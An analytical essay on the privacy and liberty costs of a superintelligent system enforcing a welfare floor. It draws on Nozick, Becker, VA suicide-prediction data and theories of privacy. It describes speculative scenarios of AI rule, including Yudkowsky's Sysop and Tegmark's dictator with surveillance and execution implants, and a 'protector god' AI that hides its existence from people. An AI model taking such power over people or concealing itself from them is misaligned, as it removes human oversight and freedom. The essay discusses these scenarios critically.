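# The privacy and liberty costs of enforcing a welfare floor under superintelligence

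## The guarantee and the objection to enforcing it

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare below which nobody is to fall. The idea is familiar from political philosophy and welfare states, and it has returned in writing about superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that far exceeds human beings in practically every kind of thinking. Such a system might produce enough for everyone and be able to keep track of everyone. Some proposals would therefore have it hold everybody above some minimum and otherwise leave them alone.

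A welfare floor can be high or low. A low one might guarantee only that nobody starves, suffers torture or lives in captivity. Hardly anyone disputes those guarantees, so any problem with such a floor must lie in how it is enforced.

A welfare floor can be promised as a guarantee or as a provision. Under a guarantee, the guarantor (the superintelligent system, or an institution that uses one) promises to keep anyone from falling below the floor, whatever the cause. Under a provision, everyone is promised certain resources, such as a monthly sum, but the promise doesn't cover what happens to those resources afterwards. A generous provision would keep nearly everyone above a low floor, so the two can look alike. The difference shows when a man receives his money on the first of the month and loses it to a violent brother on the second. The provision has already been fulfilled, but the guarantee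 requires somebody to step in.

Privacy is a person's control over what others know about her, such as her health, meals, quarrels or bank balance. Liberty, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to act without interference from others. Philosophers also use a more demanding sense, non-domination, which means not being subject to a power one cannot control, even a kindly one. A slave whose master gives no orders all day has liberty in the ordinary sense that day, but is still subject to the master's power and so lacks non-domination.

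### The five steps

The enforcement objection is the liberal argument that a guaranteed floor costs everyone some of both. It runs as follows.

1. Whoever promises that nobody falls below the floor must act in every case where someone otherwise would.
2. The guarantor can act only on cases that it detects in time.
3. To detect every case, it must watch everyone's condition.
4. To act on every case, it must hold a standing power to intervene in anyone's life, even against resistance.
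5. To live under that watch and that power is already to lose some privacy and some liberty, even if the guarantor never misuses either.

Enforcing the floor therefore takes some privacy and liberty from everyone, including people who would never have come near it. The arrangement resembles insurance that nobody may decline.

Steps 1 and 2 mostly explain what "guarantee" means: a promise that leaves out cases nobody noticed is only a promise to try. Step 3 adds that the guarantor doesn't know in advance where those cases are. If a man keeps a woman locked in his cellar, his house looks like its neighbors from the street, so a guarantor that doesn't yet know which cellar to look in needs some way of knowing about all of them. Step 4 mentions resistance because captors do not give up their victims on request. Only step 5 makes a claim about what matters morally, and a reader could accept the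 other four steps without accepting it.

The argument applies even if the guarantor is benevolent, so evidence of the system's good character does not settle the matter. This distinguishes it from the more common fear that a powerful AI will turn on people or fall into the hands of a tyrant. The argument also does not prove that a floor is a bad idea. Someone might work through all five steps and conclude that ending torture is worth the loss of privacy and liberty.

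Existing states have never had to accept the full loss of privacy and liberty that the guarantee requires, because they could not carry out steps 3 and 4 even if they tried. They pass laws and pay benefits, and some people still fall below the floor. A society with a system that runs continuously and can attend to millions of people at once could enforce the guarantee, but it would also have to accept those losses.

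### Nozick on patterns

An earlier version of the objection appears in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick held that a distribution of goods is just if it came about through just steps, whatever its final shape. Rival theories require the distribution to fit a pattern, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to need. His best-known argument against them concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from any distribution that seems just, called D1. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him twenty-five cents from every ticket to a home game. Over one season a million people gladly pay to watch, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Everybody was entitled to what they held under D1, and each fan chose to give him a little of it, so Nozick asks how the new distribution, D2, could be unjust. To preserve D1,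 somebody would have to forbid the payments or keep taking the money back. The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023) quotes his general claim that no such pattern can be "continuously realized without continuous interference with people's lives".

Most of what free people do with their property would leave a welfare floor intact, so a floor is much less easily upset than a pattern such as equality. Suppose everyone starts with $10,000 and the floor is $5,000. The first ticket sold to see Chamberlain makes holdings unequal, but even a million sales leave every fan well above the floor, because each has lost only twenty-five cents. A fan would have to pay the surcharge twenty thousand times to fall to the minimum. Gifts within families, which Nozick thought an embarrassment for patterned theories, also leave the floor intact unless the giver falls below it.

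Nozick acknowledged that the weaker a pattern is, the more likely a system of free transfers is to satisfy it. He conjectured that every pattern is either unstable or satisfied by such a system. A welfare floor is unstable, but only barely, because a few people will gamble everything away, give it to a sect or lose it to a drought. Nobody can say in advance who will need help, so enforcing a floor requires constant monitoring but only occasional interference, whereas enforcing equality requires constant interference. The objection to enforcing a floor therefore focuses on detection and the standing power to intervene, while Nozick focused on the exchanges that would have to be forbidden.

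He also acknowledged in a footnote that some invisible-hand process might bring a distribution back to its pattern whenever it strayed, without anyone directing it, but wrote only that this possibility deserved investigation. Such a process is hard to imagine for equality but less hard for a floor, since a regular payment to everybody would lift many of those who fall below it without anyone having to identify them.

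Nozick also complained that patterned theories undermine themselves. As the Fraser Institute puts his point, if people may not dispose of their shares as they choose, it is hard to see in what sense the shares are theirs. A welfare floor faces a small version of this problem. Suppose a man wants to sell his last loaf. The guarantor can forbid the sale, which leaves him free to eat the loaf but not to trade it. Or it can let him sell the loaf and bring him another, which requires knowing that he has run out and finding a second loaf. The second course respects his choices better but depends more on detection.

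On the question of who funds the guarantee, Nozick thought taxes on earnings were "on a par with forced labor", even if they fell only on what people earn beyond their basic needs. That argument is much weaker where machines do the work. It still has some force, because he wanted to extend it to interest and profits, and somebody may own the machines. But the objection to enforcement doesn't depend on it, because even if the guaranteed goods cost nothing, the guarantor would still have to know who lacked them.

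The parts of the example floor that concern torture and captivity are not about the distribution of goods, and on these Nozick is an awkward ally for the objection, because he defended a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* lists this defence, against anarchists who think any state "intrinsically immoral", among the book's main topics.) Such a state forbids torture and punishes torturers, but it doesn't guarantee that torture never happens. Guaranteeing that would require someone to reach the torturer before he starts, or very soon after, which raises Nozick's worries about preventive restraint. He used the term for any restriction that lowers the risk of people violating the rights of others, such as a duty to report to an official once a week. He thought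 his principles ruled out such restraint where the feared wrong depends on a decision that the person has not yet made. Where it was permissible, he thought those who gained security from it owed compensation to those it burdened, many of whom would never have hurt anyone.

Watching everybody looks like requiring the weekly report from everyone, permanently. A defender of the floor could answer that the protection itself compensates people for being watched. Nozick's own theory leaves room for this answer, since his principle of compensation leads to protection even for people who do not pay. The answer is reasonable for anyone with a real chance of needing rescue, but protection is poor compensation for someone who is already safe and minds being watched.

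### Two pictures of a guarantor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the safety of advanced AI, described one such guarantor in 2001 in his Sysop Scenario ("sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer). He began from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads, minds that run on computers instead of brains, and live in communities called polises. Yudkowsky thought Egan had skipped a problem. If each new superintelligence became the basis of its own polis and people chose the one whose rules they liked, sooner or later one of these systems would be an aggressor and would take over everyone without impregnable defences. If all the defences were impregnable, the result would be worse, because a ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims in what he called a hell polis, and nobody outside could stop it. His remedy was a single underlying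 operating system for the whole solar system, under a benevolent superintelligence.

This Sysop guarantees that nobody can build a private world in which to abuse another sentient being. For subsistence, the scenario offers something closer to a provision than a guarantee. Each living person may upload and take a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay behind on Earth. Anyone who creates a new person must give that person a minimum allotment of matter, energy or computing power, so that people cannot copy themselves into poverty. Yudkowsky describes no rule for refilling the share of someone who squanders it.

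He writes little about monitoring, but his examples depend on it. A person who hates interference could do what he liked with the matter he controls and never notice the Sysop, until he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and his controls returned an error message. To catch this in time, the Sysop must also monitor what he does with his matter the rest of the time. Even on an Earth full of people who had refused the new technology, the Sysop would keep a presence, unobtrusive if possible, to make sure that nobody used a home computer to build a mind and torment it.

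Everything else remains free, and Yudkowsky insisted that omnipotence need not mean meddling. This is the most attractive form of the floor because it interferes very little, but it still meets every condition in step 5. He also argued that people fear power because evolution made human beings prone to abuse it, and that a machine need not share the flaw. If he is right, that answers the worry about misuse, but step 5 never assumed misuse. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, among others, holds that rule by even a benevolent superintelligence is domination. Yudkowsky did write, in effect, that he would lose his reason for wanting a Sysop if someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop would not help.

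The other, much harsher picture is the "benevolent dictator" in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a superintelligence that runs the world to make people flourish. It is one of twelve futures in the book, and Tegmark lists its drawbacks and leaves readers to judge it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a cheat sheet that the Future of Life Institute published with the book, sums it up as an AI that everybody knows is in charge and whose strict rules most people think are a good thing.

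The dictator meets everyone's basic needs, repairs their bodies and has practically abolished crime, so in Tegmark's telling, anyone who still suffers chooses to. Everyone has a bracelet or implant capable of "real-time surveillance, punishment, sedation and execution".

People's remaining freedom is mostly the choice of where to live. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors for people of different tastes, among them a knowledge sector, a hedonistic sector, several pious ones and a libertarian one with no local rules. Universal rules forbid people everywhere to harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and sectors can add local rules. Tegmark writes that people are "initially free" to move between sectors whenever they want, but rule-breakers can end up in a prison sector. Someone who breaks only a local rule may choose between the punishment and permanent banishment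 from that sector. For example, two women who fall in love where the local rules forbid it must either go to jail or leave their friends behind for good. Every child learns at school that moving is allowed. This safeguard also matters to the Archipelago proposal, a scheme of separate communities whose members may always leave.

Some inhabitants of Tegmark's scenario want more say over their society but keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. They are fictional and prove nothing about real people, but they illustrate how a power can shape conduct without being used. The scenario gives the objection only limited support, because the dictator enforces population limits and religious codes along with the floor, and much of what is repellent in the scenario comes from those rules. Preventing starvation does not require the power to execute people. Without the extra rules,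 the dictator would be left with surveillance and some means of stopping a violent person, which is roughly what the Sysop has.

In Tegmark's other scenarios, the level of surveillance does not always change with what is promised. His "gatekeeper" AI promises only that nobody will build a second superintelligence. It watches for attempts using the least intrusive technology it can find, and ignores all other human misery. His "protector god" monitors everyone as closely as the dictator does, but hides its existence, and to stay hidden it lets some preventable suffering happen. People in that world lose as much privacy as they would under the dictator, but get no guarantee in return. A society he takes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* is a mixed case. Its government pays everyone a basic income large enough for any reasonable need, which requires no inspection of anyone's life. To keep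 people safe, however, the society also runs a network of neural implants that can monitor their senses and switch off their control of their limbs when they seem about to commit a crime.

The main replies to the objection challenge different steps. Two dispute step 5. The first is that monitoring by machines alone causes no loss of privacy, and the second is that power used well causes no loss of liberty. Opt-in guarantees cover only those who enrol, so the "everyone" in step 3 would no longer apply. A guaranteed exit is meant to reduce the watching and the power in steps 3 and 4 to what is needed to keep the way out open. Unconditional provision withdraws the promise in step 1.

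## Why a guarantee needs detection

According to the first three steps of the enforcement objection, keeping a promise that nobody falls below the floor requires watching everyone. Ordinary law enforcement looks like a counterexample. Police don't watch every road, and most speeding goes unpunished, yet most drivers keep roughly to the limit because they might get a ticket.

### Deterring an offence and catching a fall

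The standard explanation in economics comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of other uses of his time. On average he ends up with Y − pf, where Y is his gain from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the money value of the punishment. If an offence brings in 100 and the chance of conviction is 1%, any fine above 10,000 makes the offence a loss on average, since 1% of 10,000 is 100. The police can therefore deter the offence by checking only one case in a hundred, provided the fine is large enough.

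For offenders who care only about the average result, Becker concluded that the state should push p close to zero and raise f to match. Detection costs money, while a heavy punishment that courts seldom impose costs society no more than a light one that they impose often. (The evidence he cited suggested that real offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, in which case some detection is worth paying for.)

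Random checks backed by fines deter only people who can decide not to offend. The threat of a fine cannot stop an old man from slipping in the bath, a woman from developing a tumour or, in most cases, someone from sinking into despair. A guarantor that checks a random 1% of people will find about 1% of those in such trouble.

Deterrence falls short of a guarantee even where the harm is deliberate. Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted", and his answer is generally more than none. He wanted to minimise a total loss, L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO, where O is the number of offences, D the net harm they do, C the cost of police and courts, and the last term the cost of punishments to society (b converts the cost to the offender into the cost to everyone). Past some point, preventing one more offence costs more than the offence does. Deterrence also has diminishing returns. For major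 American felonies, the studies he relied on generally found that a 10% rise in either the chance of conviction (p) or the punishment (f) cut offences by less than 10%. Some people will take captives whatever the penalty. A guarantor still has to reach those captives, and a severe penalty gives the captors more reason to hide them well.

Becker remarked that technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers make it cheaper to catch offenders. A superintelligent guarantor might bring the cost of detection close to zero. But his formula has no term for the privacy that innocent people lose, and they would lose it even if detection were free.

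### What the guarantor would have to know

How closely the guarantor has to watch people depends on what the floor promises. An income floor needs the least monitoring, because banks and employers already report a great deal to tax offices, and the guarantor could compare each person's reported income with the minimum. This would still miss people such as a wife whose husband controls the account in her name.

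People can also go hungry with money in the bank. A man with dementia may forget to eat, and a parent may withhold food from one child but not another. To enforce a food floor, the guarantor would have to know what food comes into each home and who eats it, or weigh everyone regularly.

To enforce a floor of physical safety, the guarantor would often need to know what happens inside people's homes. A street camera will not show a husband hitting his wife at home, so the guarantor would need microphones or motion sensors there, or regular examinations for injuries. Pain is harder to detect because two people with equally worn hips can suffer very differently, and the guarantor would have to rely on what they report or on measurements taken inside their bodies. Despair may show only in what a person writes in private and which friends they have stopped calling, or it may not show at all, because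 people often hide it.

A guarantor needs more intimate data to enforce a floor defined by states of mind than one defined by possessions. It also needs more data, because each piece is less conclusive. A bank balance shows whether someone has less than the minimum, but a contented person may keep a gloomy diary, and the guarantor would have to know much more about that person to recognize the contentment. Someone who designs a floor therefore has a reason to define it by resources, even if she thinks happiness is what ultimately matters.

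### False alarms

Any detector misses some people who are below the floor and raises false alarms about some who are above it. When few people are below the floor, even a very low rate of false alarms produces a great many false alarms.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or 800,000 people, are below the floor, and that a detector catches 99.9% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 799,200 people who need help and misses 800. It also flags about 8.0 million people who are fine, so about ten of every eleven alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 of the people who are not below the floor. The table keeps the 99.9% catch rate and varies the rate of false alarms.

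| People above the floor wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.0 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 99% |

A detector that catches nearly everyone below the floor is right in about half of its alarms when its false-alarm rate equals the share of people below the floor. If fewer people fall below the floor and the false-alarm rate stays the same, a larger proportion of the guarantor's visits go to people who didn't need one. For example, if the guarantor brings the number below the floor down to 1 person in a million, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 will be right in only about 1% of its alarms.

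These figures also describe a single round of checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a check every day, the average person would get a mistaken alarm about every two years and nine months. In practice the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, whose ordinary habits resemble misery, such as hermits, people who fast for religious reasons and couples who shout. The harm depends partly on what follows an alarm, since a mistaken phone call is far less harmful than a mistaken rescue by force. But somebody or something has to investigate each alarm before dismissing it, which means scrutinizing millions of people who were fine.

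### A real search for people in danger

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run a search of this kind, called REACH VET, for patients at high risk of suicide. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Each month a statistical model scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years and picks out the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment, contact the patient and offer help such as a written safety plan for a crisis. The deployed model used 61 variables from health records. These included past suicide attempts, prescriptions, emergency visits and diagnoses such as depression, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at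 high risk* (2025).

David Shulkin, who ordered the programme into clinical use, told the same outlet that staff passed on stories of astonished veterans. He recalled one question, "How did you know that this was the worst time of my life?", which could express either gratitude or alarm.

Such calls do not show how often the model is right. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, ran the model on VA records from five months of 2018 and compared its scores with outcomes over the next 30 days. In an average month, it flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients, and 179 patients died by suicide, 3.4 of whom had been flagged. The model missed 98.1% of the suicides, and only 0.054% of the people it flagged died by suicide that month.

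The model is much better than chance, since the suicide rate among flagged patients was about nineteen times the rate among the rest. Its low share of correct alarms is partly due to the length of the list. If only 180 people would die, even a perfect model that had to name 6,300 could be right about at most 2.8% of them. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, 5.2% of the alarms were correct and the model missed 85.5% of the cases. Clinicians may have saved some of the flagged patients, making the model look less accurate than it was, but Harris and colleagues thought this effect was small.

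Evaluations of the programme are mixed. McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged patients with those just below the cutoff, and both groups with similar patients from before the programme began. They found more new safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and a 5% reduction in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt, but no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect on deaths. Their two-year estimate was compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more, and they estimated that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. The programme may save some lives, but it could not come near a guarantee, because saving every flagged patient would have prevented fewer than 2% of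 the suicides in the months that Harris and colleagues studied.

The search is also limited to people in the VA's records. Government Executive reports that 49.6% of the veterans who killed themselves in 2022 had received neither health care nor benefits from the department.

The VA also asks people directly, which is less intrusive than searching their records. According to Audacy, 88% of veterans who had received VA care in the year to March 2026 completed an annual screen for suicide risk. But McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides occurred among patients whose answers to a standard question about suicidal thoughts had raised no concern. Some of these patients may have hidden their thoughts, and others may have had none when they were asked.

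REACH VET is not an unusually bad predictor. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. It used the likelihood ratio, which is the share of real cases that a test catches divided by the share of other people it wrongly flags. The pooled ratios for real models were between 6.5 and 9.9, compared with 999 for the detector in the worked example. About 1 in 10,000 people in the general population die by suicide each year, which matches the share below the floor in that example. At that rate, a ratio of 10 would make one alarm in a thousand true. For half of the alarms to be true, the ratio would have to be about a thousand times higher.

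Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering all of them proven aftercare, regardless of predicted risk.

Suicide is unusually hard to predict because the act may be weeks or months away and the person may not yet have decided on it. A guarantor that looks for hunger only has to recognise a present condition, so detection for material floors is easier than the record of suicide prediction suggests. That record is a closer guide to floors that concern despair, but most of the models were simple statistical tools that used hospital files, and a superintelligence would be more sophisticated and have more information.

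### Better inference or more data

With a given detector, the guarantor can only trade one kind of error for the other. If it raises the alarm threshold, it disturbs fewer people who are fine but misses more who are not. A more capable detector could reduce both errors at once. Existing models probably leave a good deal of room for improvement, since they use a small part of what a perceptive doctor would notice.

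But better reasoning cannot extract information that the data do not contain. If two veterans have identical files and only one of them is about to kill himself, no analyst, however clever, can tell from the files which one. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit*, a Swedish study, gives a lack of information in the data as one possible reason why earlier models did only moderately well. To tell the two veterans apart, the guarantor has to learn more about them.

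The VA's own research has gone in this direction. Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, matched each patient who had died by suicide with living patients who had the same REACH VET risk score, so that the existing model could not tell them apart. They then used software to count words and phrases, including words about family and pleasure, in doctors' and nurses' notes from the weeks before the death. The notes improved prediction somewhat, mostly for patients whom REACH VET had placed at low or moderate risk. A guarantor would otherwise miss these patients, and finding them required analyzing notes of their conversations with clinicians.

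REACH VET 2.0, which went into use in June 2025, also uses more information about patients' lives. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, up from 61, and claims that it identifies cases better. The more intimate data also made the search fairer. Government Executive reports that the new risk factors include sexual trauma during military service and violence by a partner. The VA added them after journalists found that the old model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women.

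Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who cut the original model from 381 variables to 61, told Government Executive that accuracy rises as variables are added, then flattens and eventually falls. It falls largely because models trained on few cases treat coincidences as patterns. A superintelligence might be less prone to this error, in which case it would gain more from the extra data.

The guarantor could limit the intrusion by searching in two stages, with a light check on everyone and a close inspection only of those who raise concern. In the worked example, this would cut the number of people under close inspection from 8 billion to about 8.8 million. But the second stage cannot find anyone the first missed. To keep misses very low, the guarantor must either make the first check more intrusive or refer many more people for the second. If it referred 5% of humanity, it would closely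 inspect 400 million people.

A superintelligence could also react quickly instead of predicting. A guarantor can respond to a man climbing over the railing of a bridge without having foreseen it a month earlier, but only if it is watching the bridge. Where warning signs are weak, a superintelligence would therefore probably make fewer errors at the expense of privacy, because it would need to know more about people's lives. Whether people lose privacy if that knowledge stays inside a machine is a separate question.

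### Promising 99 percent

The best reply to step 3 is to promise slightly less. If the guarantor promised to help only 99% of those who would fall below the floor, it could leave 8,000 of the 800,000 people in the worked example without help and still keep its promise. It might then not need to monitor most of the population, because hardship is not spread evenly. Famine strikes particular districts, most hungry people will say that they are hungry, and doctors and neighbours notice many of the rest. On this view, step 3 applies to "everyone" only if the promise allows no exceptions, and no sensible institution would make such a promise.

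Some evidence suggests that cases cluster. Spittal and colleagues cite a study of patients who had visited mental health specialists, in which the 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. Kessler told Government Executive that if the VA concentrated on veterans recently in hospital, it could reach three times as many of those who go on to kill themselves with the same money and effort. Watching fewer people, chosen more carefully, can apparently do better than scanning everyone with a crude tool. But 48% is far below 99%, and nobody knows how quickly the amount of watching needed rises between the two. The reply is strongest for income and food, because people who lack them usually have good reason to come forward, but a promise covering despair might require watching nearly everybody, even at 99%.

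The campaign against polio shows how hard the last few cases can be to eliminate. Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* reports that cases have fallen by 99% since 1988 and that the campaign still lacks the money to finish. Wild polio cases fell to five in 2021 but rose to 99 in 2024, and PBS reports that officials have missed at least six of their own deadlines for eradication. EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* reports 41 cases in 2025, all from 24 districts of Pakistan and Afghanistan.

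Polio spreads again if the campaign stops early, which is the main reason to pay for eliminating the last 1% of cases. Hunger and most illnesses do not spread from the few people a guarantor overlooks, so stopping at 99% is easier to defend for those problems. Captivity and torture are more like polio, because if captors learn which places the guarantor doesn't watch, they will take their victims there, and the share of people left unprotected will grow.

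A guarantor finds the easy cases first, so the last 1% would mostly be people whom somebody is hiding, people who see nobody, and people who conceal their own state. Some of the worst cases would be among them, and they might stay below the floor for years while the guarantor truthfully reported that it had kept its promise. Most people might gladly accept a small risk of being missed in exchange for being left alone if everyone carried the same risk. But the risk would fall mostly on these groups, and a woman locked in a cellar isn't helped by the guarantor's success with the other 99%.

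The guarantor would also have to check whether it was really catching 99%. Sampling works for this, because the aim is to measure how many people it misses, not to rescue each of them. If it misses 8,000 people below the floor in a population of 8 billion, or one in a million, a thorough inspection of 100 million people chosen at random, a little over 1% of humanity, would find about 100 of them. That is enough to estimate the total to within about 20%. The inspection would have to be compulsory, because a man with a captive in his cellar would decline to take part.

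## Is privacy lost if only a machine watches?

A guarantor could watch everyone without revealing what it sees. It might notice that a man drinks alone every night, conclude that he is still above the floor, and never mention the drinking to his wife, his employer or any official. A defender of the guarantee can then deny that the man has lost any privacy. If the defender is right, half of step 5 is removed, but philosophers disagree about what counts as losing privacy.

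### Access and control

On the access account of privacy, a person loses privacy only when someone obtains information about her. On the control account, she loses it as soon as she can no longer decide who obtains that information. People usually keep secrets by deciding who hears them, so the two accounts usually agree, but they differ when a person has lost control over information that no one has yet obtained.

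In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) defends the access account with a story about a diary. A man leaves his diary in a café, comes back half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. She tells him truthfully that she picked it up to keep it safe and never opened it. For thirty minutes he could not control who read it, but Macnish thinks he lost no privacy. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar point in 1975 about a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that sees through walls. In her view, he violates nobody's right to privacy until he points it at someone's house.

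Julie Inness, whom Macnish considers the most thorough defender of the control account, described a woman who drags a friend into a closet so that an eavesdropper cannot hear them. He hears nothing, yet Inness thinks he has invaded their privacy, because they had to hide in a place that should have been theirs to control. Macnish replies that the eavesdropper has only threatened their privacy. People would shout "you're invading my privacy" in such a case, but Macnish thinks they would choose those words for being quick and forceful.

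The dispute gained practical importance in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet data in bulk. Analysts read very little of it. The agencies had invaded the privacy of whole populations under the control account, but only that of the people whose data somebody opened under the access account.

Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, agrees with Macnish about the diary but thinks a control account can accommodate the case. He says a person has leeway control over a secret if she can choose whether others learn it. She has source control if she is the source of any disclosure that occurs, for example because she freely tells the secret. Menges takes the distinction from the debate about free will. In a standard example from that debate, a voter has a chip in his brain that would force him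 to vote for Obama if he showed any sign of doing otherwise. He votes for Obama of his own accord and the chip does nothing, so he seems responsible for his vote even though he could not have voted differently.

Menges then changes the café story to match. The stranger has firmly decided to read the last page before three o'clock. At five to three the owner, unaware of her decision, asks her to read it. She would have read it anyway, but she learned its contents from him, so he kept source control. If privacy is source control, unread data in an agency's computers do not reduce it.

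People under a guarantor lose leeway control because they cannot decide to keep the guarantor out. If privacy consists in leeway control, the privacy half of step 5 is true whatever kind of machine does the watching. The access account and Menges's account are more favourable to the guarantor, but the diary story does not show that people keep their privacy under one, because the stranger kept the diary shut. A guarantor that has to know how the man is doing must open the diary and read it every day. So on these two accounts, people keep their privacy under a guarantor only if reading by a machine does not count.

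In 2018, Macnish assumed that the reader was human and left open whether automated searches count as access. He acknowledged at the end of his article that if they do, the agencies had grossly violated privacy across all the data they searched.

### Posner's argument

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, argued in December 2005 that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted in Healy 2005, *Posner forgets himself*). He was defending the National Security Agency (NSA), which had been monitoring communications without warrants. He reasoned that the agency collects far too much for people to read, so computers first sift it for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter. He argued that this sifting doesn't invade privacy, because a computer is not sentient, and that it even protects privacy by keeping most of the data from reaching an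 intelligence officer.

Machine monitoring has the advantage that a machine that dismisses nearly all cases by itself would spare most people a visit from a human inspector. A society that tried to enforce a welfare floor with human inspectors would have to send them into every home.

But Posner accepted, in a passage that Young (2006) reproduces, that the legal restrictions on intelligence surveillance apply once a program has picked out a conversation and an officer wants to read it. The Manhattan Institute's *Computers Can't Eavesdrop* makes the same argument about sentience more mockingly, claiming that anyone who feels violated when his emails pass through the NSA's computers must believe that his individuality can "spark interest even in silicon chips".

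TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, objected that the argument would let the government gather nearly everything citizens say or do, as long as computers did the gathering. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, held that the most important issue is not whether a computer or a human scrutinises people. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier also rejected the idea that monitoring counts only when a person sees the results. He cited a British programme that collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo users who were not suspected of any wrongdoing.

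These replies show that Posner's conclusion is alarming, but they don't identify the flaw in his argument, which is the premise about sentience. In 2005, sentience was a safe way to separate people from machines, because the machines in question matched phone numbers and keywords. They felt nothing, understood nothing and had no opinion of anyone. A superintelligent guarantor would understand a great deal, even if it still felt nothing.

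### A neighbour's cat

Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, better explain why privacy might not be lost when only a machine watches. In their view, people want privacy mainly because they care how others see them. A man ordinarily knows more about himself than others do, so he can choose what to reveal and present himself differently to his colleagues and his sister. He also learns about himself from how they respond, and if nobody laughs when he tries to be witty, he may conclude that he isn't. Elliott and Soifer think that people become autonomous partly through this process, and that the process would be impossible in front of someone who already knew everything about them.

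An observer threatens this interest only if it can attach meaning to what it observes. Most people would agree that a woman's privacy is safer when a neighbour's cat watches her through her window than when the cat's owner does. Borrowing a phrase from Macnish's later work, Elliott and Soifer concluded that AI systems are more like the cat than the owner because they lack "semantic understanding".

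This defence gets weaker as the guarantor gets better at its job. A cat cannot tell a religious fast from starvation, or a loud couple from a violent one. To avoid false alarms, a guarantor has to understand what the fast means to the person fasting and what the couple are saying. A guarantor that could enforce a demanding floor would therefore be much more like the owner. The defence works better for a low floor defined by resources, because a program that compares bank balances with a minimum needs no more understanding than a thermostat.

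In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for the bold claim that ChatGPT is already a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. A sceptic could insist that even a superintelligence would only simulate understanding. But it is hard to see why the man who drinks should mind simulated understanding less than real understanding if the guarantor could answer any question about him, predict which of his secrets would shame him most, and choose the words most likely to comfort him.

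The results for the three accounts are as follows.

| Account of privacy | Data stored but never searched | Searched by a program that understands nothing | Searched by a machine that understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeway control | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Source control (Menges) | Kept | Kept | Lost, if the machine is another agent |
| Access (Macnish) | Kept | Kept, if access requires understanding | Lost, if understanding is enough |

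A defender could return to sentience and say that people lose privacy only when a conscious observer watches them. Their privacy would then depend on whether the guarantor is conscious, which may be impossible to find out. It would also be strange for the man to lose his privacy on the day an engineer made the guarantor conscious, when it had known the same facts and acted on them in the same way the day before.

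A more promising defence is that the guarantor might understand everything without judging anyone. Elliott and Soifer sometimes describe the relevant kind of meaning as including the observer's own reaction, and a machine might have no reaction at all. People undress more easily for a doctor than for a neighbour partly because they expect the doctor not to care. But patients normally choose to see the doctor, and most would object if he watched them undress at home without their consent, even if he was indifferent.

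Elliott and Soifer (2017), in *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state*, begin from the worry that if human beings have a right to privacy, an all-seeing God seems to violate it constantly. They argue that God has a defensible excuse. Whether or not they are right, the worry arises only because God understands what he sees, which is why being watched by a cat doesn't raise it.

The law may also have to account for machine observers. Kerr (2019) concluded in *Schrödinger's Robot* that legal theory must extend its idea of privacy relationships to robots and AIs that meet certain conditions of knowledge. He thought a growing number of machines already had such qualities.

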